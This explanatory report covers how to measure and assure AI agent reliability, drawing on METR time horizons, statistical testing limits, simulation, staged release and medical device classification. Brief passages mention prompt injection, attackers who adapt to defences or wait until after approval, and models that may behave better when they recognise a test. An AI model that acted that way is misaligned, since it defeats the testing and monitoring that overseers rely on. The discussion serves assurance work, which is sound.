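Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person takes to do the task. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success. A 27-hour horizon refers to human time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

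In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated the best horizon at about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The new tasks were needed because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones.

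The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that handling the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

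### Horizons at higher success rates

An agent that fails half the time is of little use to anyone who can't check its work. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires. Success then decays with task length much as a radioactive material decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, then

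chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

horizon at success rate p = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

For an agent with a 27-hour half-life, the second formula gives a maximum task length of about 8.7 hours at 80% success and 23 minutes at 99%. A firm that needs 99% success could use the agent only for tasks up to about a seventieth of its half-life.

METR's measured horizons shrink faster than Ord's model predicts as the required success rate rises. Kwa, West and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model makes them nearly a third as long. The gap was similar for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to METR's report, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would have predicted 44 minutes at 80%.

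| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both 99% figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

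Ord's model fits badly mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. METR examined tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length carried the same risk of failure, six runs would all give the same result on fewer than a tenth of these tasks.

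The same pattern appears across many models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on all its runs at a task or failed on all of them. If the runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the model and the length of the task, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

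Mixing easy and hard tasks can explain part of the faster decline. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate is ten times as high on half of the tasks. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is then about 4.1 times its 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times if all tasks were equally hard. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the agent's success rate falls to 80% at a shorter task length.

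A firm that can tell which tasks its agent always completes could safely assign it some that take people many hours. Otherwise, the firm should expect less from it than Ord's model predicts, and may have to keep to tasks of a few minutes.

Even shortening tasks might not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take a human between about 2 and 30 minutes, length barely predicts difficulty for AI. Both 99% figures in the table fall within this range, so a firm that cut its tasks from 20 minutes to five might see little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies in which human time was a poor predictor of difficulty in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant work. The link between length and failure is therefore strongest for software tasks, which METR mostly uses.

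METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their internal AI work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from capability scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But gaps this large are a good reason for firms to measure agents on their own work.

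### Rephrased requests, faulty tools and changed interfaces

Rabanser and colleagues made tasks harder in three ways and measured how agents performed. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

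Each agent first attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules. The main metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

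| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Discrimination | The chance that a random success had a higher confidence rating than a random failure |
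| Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency also covers the agent's actions and costs. The team measured predictability with the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

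Consistency was low for every model. An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task it solves in all five runs, but only 0.36 on a task it solves in four. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved before, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever it could. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

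Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The metric may also be partly responsible, since a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets the top consistency score of 1.

Surprisingly, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools were faulty or interfaces changed. Paraphrased requests lowered accuracy more, by amounts that varied greatly between models, and the newest models showed modest improvement. An agent can see that a login has failed and try again, but nothing alerts it when it has misunderstood a request. For the same reason, a tool that returned a plausible but wrong figure would probably do more harm than one that stopped working.

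GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, and robustness did not vary systematically between them. Robustness is an agent's success rate under disruption divided by its success rate without it, so an agent that drops from 90% to 81% on easy tasks and from 50% to 45% on hard ones has a robustness of 0.9 on both. The result suggests that disruption did not eliminate a larger share of an agent's successes on harder tasks, but agents may still have made more errors on them.

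Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. Both measures were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks. A firm that sends only doubtful cases to a person would therefore find the confidence ratings less useful on the tasks where it most needs them.

The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations in τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, but the team warns that even a few could rule out an agent for high-stakes work.

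The small gain in reliability over two years of releases came mostly from τ-bench, with hardly any improvement on GAIA. The team suggests that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended ones can go wrong in more ways. That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in subject, tools and scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of open-endedness. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, adds that some agents are reliable on open-ended reasoning but struggle with structured customer service. So the two environments may be difficult in different ways.

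The study was also limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The study did not include deliberate attacks.

### Consistent success on easy questions

Variety can cause errors even when every case is easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The team used these answers to calculate single-try accuracy and a much stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers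 in all.

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% on single tries and a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

If errors were independent, an agent with 97.8% single-try accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall in strict scores came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from variation between runs. The compounding formula therefore exaggerates the difficulty here, as it does for METR's tasks.

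Success on one variant poorly predicted success on the others. In most groups where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Some errors occurred when a question changed a detail of a famous puzzle and the model gave the answer to the original. A firm that tests an agent on typical requests could easily miss such cases.

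Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one group of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while the other three caused few errors. Checking a model's answers with another company's model may therefore catch fewer errors than a buyer would expect.

People are also poor judges of which questions are hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about images, while models did worst on them. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning time helped greatly with text and symbols but did little to reduce these errors. For one Gemini model, a higher reasoning setting raised the strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. An office that gives an agent scanned forms because staff find them easy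 could be putting it in a difficult environment.

The exam is harder than ordinary use because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores are not everyday error rates. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy on the whole exam. Nobody tested whether the same people could answer all four variants correctly four times each, so the strict score has no human benchmark.

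### Whether capable models become reliable anyway

A model can score highly on a benchmark and still fail when someone words the request differently. Only perfect accuracy would guarantee reliability, though some people argue that sufficiently capable models will be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to remain well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, because researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones.

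In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the weakest models could answer at least one question in nearly every group if they had 16 tries. By that measure of capability, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was almost equal to GPT-6.2 Astra, yet their strict scores were 18.6% and 92.4%. Single-try accuracy put the models in almost the same order as the strict score, so it would be nearly as useful for choosing between models for easy questions. But to decide whether the chosen model is reliable enough, a buyer needs to know how often it fails on repeated use.

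### Hostile parties, change, ambiguity and delay

Hostile parties raise the error rate by choosing cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the retailer's refund agent mishandles one kind of claim, which accounts for one of its 10,000 daily requests, so it makes one such error a day. If fraudsters discover the weakness and submit 100 of these claims in a day, the agent makes about 100 errors, even though it has not changed. Random testing gives little protection because it can easily miss a weakness that is rare in ordinary use, and a rare weakness is as useful to an attacker as a common one.

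Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Nasr, Carlini and others in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them. This shows that attackers can cause errors, but how often they do so in a given deployment depends on how many there are and what they stand to gain.

Error rates can also rise more slowly, as the environment changes. A company rewrites its refund policy, a supplier alters a database, or customers start asking about a new product, and the agent's old test results become a less accurate measure of its performance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals. Their experiment covered only format changes, which agents handled well. Changes in meaning are probably more dangerous. An agent can cope with a date in a new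 format, but if a price field that used to exclude tax starts to include it, the agent may charge the wrong amount without any sign of trouble.

Ambiguous instructions cause errors because an agent can carry out the wrong task perfectly. METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The paraphrase results are only indirect evidence about ambiguity, since the reworded requests were meant to be as clear as the originals. Accuracy on τ-bench rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks. Some of these were ambiguous but others had wrong answer keys, so the share of the improvement due to ambiguity is unknown.

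Delayed feedback can cause errors during a task because an agent may build further work on a mistake before learning of it. It can also cause errors by making it harder for developers to improve a skill during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a skill where success is slow to confirm. It also reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. This fits the idea that slow feedback holds models back, but delay may not be the cause, because designing an evaluation also takes judgement and has no single right answer.

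The evidence that difficulty raises error rates is strongest for long software tasks, reworded requests and small variations between cases, all of which researchers have measured directly. Attacks clearly cause errors too, but how often they will occur in use is much harder to predict. Surprisingly, agents mostly coped with faulty tools and changed formats when tested. The effects of ambiguity, delayed feedback and gradual change are plausible but largely assumed rather than measured in these studies. The studies do not separate ambiguity and delayed feedback from other difficulties, and none follows an agent through months of use.

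## How much testing a low error rate requires

A firm that has set an acceptable error rate still has to find out whether its system achieves it. Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on n requests and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the retailer can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

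(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to show | Trials needed without an error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 43 minutes of the refund agent's work |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7 hours of the refund agent's work |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days of the refund agent's work |
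| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for a single copy |

At 95% confidence, an agent whose error rate is above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The probability that an agent that passes is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Tests of AI agents are often much smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says 10 to 50 runs per task is typical, and recommends that an agent succeed on every run if the task is safety-critical. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calculates that a system with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%, or up to 5.8% after 50 trials. An agent that fails on average once in 50 attempts would succeed on every run of a 50-run test 36% of the time.

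### Tests in which some trials fail

An agent can make errors in a test and still meet its target, but the test has to be longer. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the retailer would need roughly these numbers of trials:

| Errors found | Trials needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1 in 3,150 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1 in 2,100 |
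| 10 | 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The retailer has to choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans 3,000 trials, finds one error, and then extends the test to 4,700 in the hope of finding no more, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

Short tests also reject many good agents. An agent that errs once in 2,000 requests has half the target error rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the retailer instead runs 17,000 trials and allows up to ten errors, the same agent has a 76% chance of passing.

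Test results can be too uncertain to show whether an agent meets a required success rate. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether changes have made an agent worse, gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials when the required rate is 85%. The agent's true success rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the method allows a verdict of insufficient evidence as well as pass or fail.

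### Classic limits on what testing can show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still come after 114 years on average.

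Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the required failure rate and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

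Faster testing can help with systems that act rarely. If a system makes one decision a day and a tester can check a decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to about 16 months. Flight controls make at least ten decisions a second, so testing them at this speed saves no time. An AI agent that makes a few important decisions a day is closer to the first case, if someone can judge its answers quickly.

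Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities on the evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

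t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To have the same chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe a billion such hours.

Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of one military-style command and control system, increasing the running time almost twelvefold raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount.

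Later writers often said that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on what testing could show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect.

Self-driving cars have a less extreme target, but it is still too strict to verify by test driving alone. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

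That is the best case, because it assumes no fatal crashes, and even a safer car will eventually be in one. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match the human injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving.

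*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It only slightly weakens the 11-billion-mile figure, because the cars would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate. That requirement is so large mainly because a 20% difference between the rates of two rare events is hard to detect.

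### Operational profiles and rare conditions

The calculations so far assume that the test cases resemble the system's real work. Testers can make them do so by drawing cases from the system's operational profile, the mix of demands it receives in use, as Musa (1993) recommended in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. For an agent, the order of events matters as well as their frequency. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes models that list the states a system can be in during use and the probability of each move between them. A tester could use such a model to generate whole customer conversations, including ones where the customer changes their mind halfway through.

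Even a test that matches the profile perfectly provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose 1% of refund requests involve a gift card, and the retailer wants to show that the agent errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 gift-card requests. It needs 3,000 gift-card trials without an error. If it draws from all refund requests at random, it needs about 300,000 trials to get that many. If it selects gift-card requests directly, it needs only 3,000.

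A low average error rate can also hide a very high one in a rare condition. If 1% of refunds involve gift cards, and the agent gets half of those wrong but only 0.1% of the others, its average error rate is about 0.6%, which is below the retailer's 1% limit.

Direct sampling saves less when many rare conditions matter. If the retailer's work consisted of 100 such conditions, each making up 1% of requests, testing all of them to the same standard would again take 300,000 trials. The retailer also can't directly sample a condition it doesn't know exists. A sensible test therefore combines targeted cases, chosen mainly for their stakes, with random ones that may reveal conditions nobody had thought of.

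### What can break the calculation

**Dependent trials.** A retailer that runs 30 test requests 100 times each gets 3,000 results, but these may provide much less evidence than 3,000 different requests would. In METR's data, models usually either succeeded or failed on every run of a task. If this always happened, the retailer would in effect have 30 trials, and seeing no errors would show only that the error rate was below 9.5%. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share equipment or operators. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows an assessor to include the probability of such dependence in the calculation. This is better than assuming independence, but it requires an estimate of that probability.

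A test may use cleaner data, simpler tools or more patient customers than the agent will encounter in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

A clean record is also weak evidence of reliability if the testers can't recognise an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a low-cost model that completed 29.6% of airline service tasks on a single try but only 8% on all five tries. When the model broke the airline's policy, no tool returned an error, so nothing alerted the operator. If the retailer's checkers notice only half of the agent's errors, 3,000 trials with no recorded errors show only that its error rate is below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

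Vague records cause similar problems. A log may record that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

A model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than in use, and running more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a closely related result about outside attackers. If an attacker leaves an agent alone until it has passed its test and interferes only afterwards, the test results are exactly the same as they would be with no attacker, so no statistical analysis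 of them can detect the attacker. The same reasoning applies to a model that changes its own behaviour, although Singh's experiments tested only attackers.

Test results apply to the version that produced them, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. An agent's version should include its instructions and tools as well as the underlying model. If the retailer updates any of these monthly, it can never collect the 300 days of error-free operation needed to show an error rate of 1 in a million, unless it can justify reusing some evidence from earlier versions.

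### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can supply far more trials than the real world. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Testers can also make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and correct for this when they estimate the overall failure rate, a method called importance sampling. For example, gift cards make up only 1% of the retailer's real requests. The retailer could include them in half of its simulated requests and give each gift card error a fiftieth of its usual weight.

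The correction requires knowing the true share of each condition, and the simulated customers have to provoke the same mistakes as real ones. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini welcomed cheap simulation. But they argued that once the number of trials is no longer the constraint, confidence depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

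Near misses, such as a wrong refund that a clerk stops in time, provide more data because they occur more often than actual harm. But predicting harm from them assumes a stable ratio between the two. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reject safety claims based on the trend in disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. They consider such trends useful only for planning. Disengagements could fall because the car drives better or because the human driver has stopped paying attention. Similarly, the refund agent's near misses could fall because it makes fewer errors or because clerks check less carefully. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that a system is safe.

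### Evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge, but they ordinarily require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as a 90% chance that a car meets its engineering goal. Many sets of probabilities fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

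For a car with no fatal crashes, this worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence that the car meets its goal, ε is the goal death rate, p is the maximum acceptable death rate, and 19 is the odds corresponding to a 95% probability. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it must drive 476 million.

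The saving is real only if the 90% confidence is justified, and nobody could justify it by inspecting a neural network. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency and can be verified by conventional methods. An AI agent could have a similar backup. *Reason Less, Verify More* uses ordinary code to block forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. High confidence in this code is reasonable, but it blocks only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

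The same approach can show how much old evidence still counts after a change. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That last figure is higher than the 69 million needed in the first city because the assessor has no independent reason to believe that the car meets its goal in the second. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a software update.

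*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a less demanding example, in which a car tested in winter has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Old evidence is therefore worth keeping, but after a change it may count for only a fraction of its original value.

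### Staged release

A developer can also release a system gradually and use each stage as evidence for the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the stages should be small. If the refund agent has handled 10,000 requests without an error, an observer with no other information should give it a 50% chance of handling another 10,000 without an error, but a 91% chance of handling another 1,000.

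According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues call this practice "confidence bootstrapping". They consider it inevitable for self-driving cars because any claim of very high safety before release has a real chance of being wrong. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) would likewise allow release when expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, as long as the developer can rely on feedback from use to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

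Staged release tests a system under real conditions, which a simulator may not reproduce. However, it exposes the public to a system that has not yet been shown to be safe. It also assumes that early users resemble later ones and that someone will notice failures and stop the system. It is a reasonable way to test a refund agent with a low spending limit, but a poor way to test a system whose first serious error could kill many people.

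Monitoring after release can also limit the damage from a system that behaves well only until it is approved. In one of Singh's experiments, a simulated banking agent faced an attacker who knew the monitor's rules. Live monitoring that could withdraw approval cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because it could not continue after losing approval.

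### Safety arguments and audits of AI agents

Since each kind of evidence has gaps, developers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some approaches also require them to list "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. A safety case makes assumptions easier to challenge, but it can't justify claiming a low error rate when the evidence is weak. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still did not agree on what failure rate they could claim for software on the sole evidence that its makers had followed the practices recommended for its safety integrity level.

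To find out whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, developers sometimes divide the task into milestones. They run the agent a few times from just before each milestone. The result is reassuring if the agent never succeeds.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones and an agent that failed all ten test runs at each. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, because it then needs four successes in a row. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it can collect the successes one at a time, and the limit is only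 ten attempts.

Both numbers also depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever it has learned from earlier attempts. The test does not check this assumption, and an agent that keeps notes on its failures could easily violate it. The developer of such an agent would need separate evidence before relying on even the lower number.

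## Medical device tiers based on intended use

A test result holds only for the conditions of the test, so regulators need to know how people will use a product before they can judge the evidence for it. Medical device regulators learn this from the maker's declared intended use, which also largely determines how strictly they control the product. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if the program offers this estimate for a doctor to consider. But if the program uses the same data to predict the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device.

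### Four ways to classify medical software

The United States sorts devices into three classes. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* gives the usual route to market for each.

| Class | Usual route | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| I | No application for most devices | Compliance with general rules, such as registration and good manufacturing practice |
| II | 510(k) notification | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market |
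| III | Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use |

A new kind of device has no predecessor to match, so US law puts it in class III automatically. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification, which moves the device to class I or II and lets later products use it as their point of comparison.

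The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed a finer scheme that classifies software by both the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role its output plays in the healthcare decision (IMDRF, 2014).

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
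| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health. The rows describe the stakes. The columns are a rough substitute for the catch rate, because a doctor who treats the output as one piece of information among several has more chance to notice an error. The FDA refers software makers to the matrix, although the matrix is not law in the United States, where the device class determines the route to market. IMDRF (2025) later built on the matrix by listing software features and giving examples of how each can create risk.

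IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, has three safety classes. Software belongs in class A if its failure can't lead to an unacceptable risk, in class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and in class C if it could cause death or serious injury. When makers classify software, they have to assume it will fail, however unlikely a fault is. They can lower its class by adding protection outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off or a clinical procedure that stops the harm. Higher classes require more design documents and testing.

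EU law puts software in class IIa by default if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold.

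These schemes can rank the same product differently. AEYE Health's software, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, is in the middle US class. But Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, lists the software's "software level of concern" as major, the highest of three levels the FDA then used to decide how much software documentation a maker had to submit.

Unlike IEC 61508, the four schemes don't set a maximum failure rate for each level. A medical tier mostly determines how much evidence the maker has to produce, who reviews it and what controls apply after sale. Regulators and makers settle the numbers separately for each device.

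### Accuracy goals for an eye-screening system

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes and upload the pictures. If the quality is good enough, the software gives one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. The intended use covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

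*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system in primary care, with 900 patients enrolled at ten practices. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the trial ended. Expert photographers took wider pictures and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre used these to decide who had more than mild retinopathy.

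The researchers discussed a sensitivity goal and a specificity goal with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the system clears.

| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

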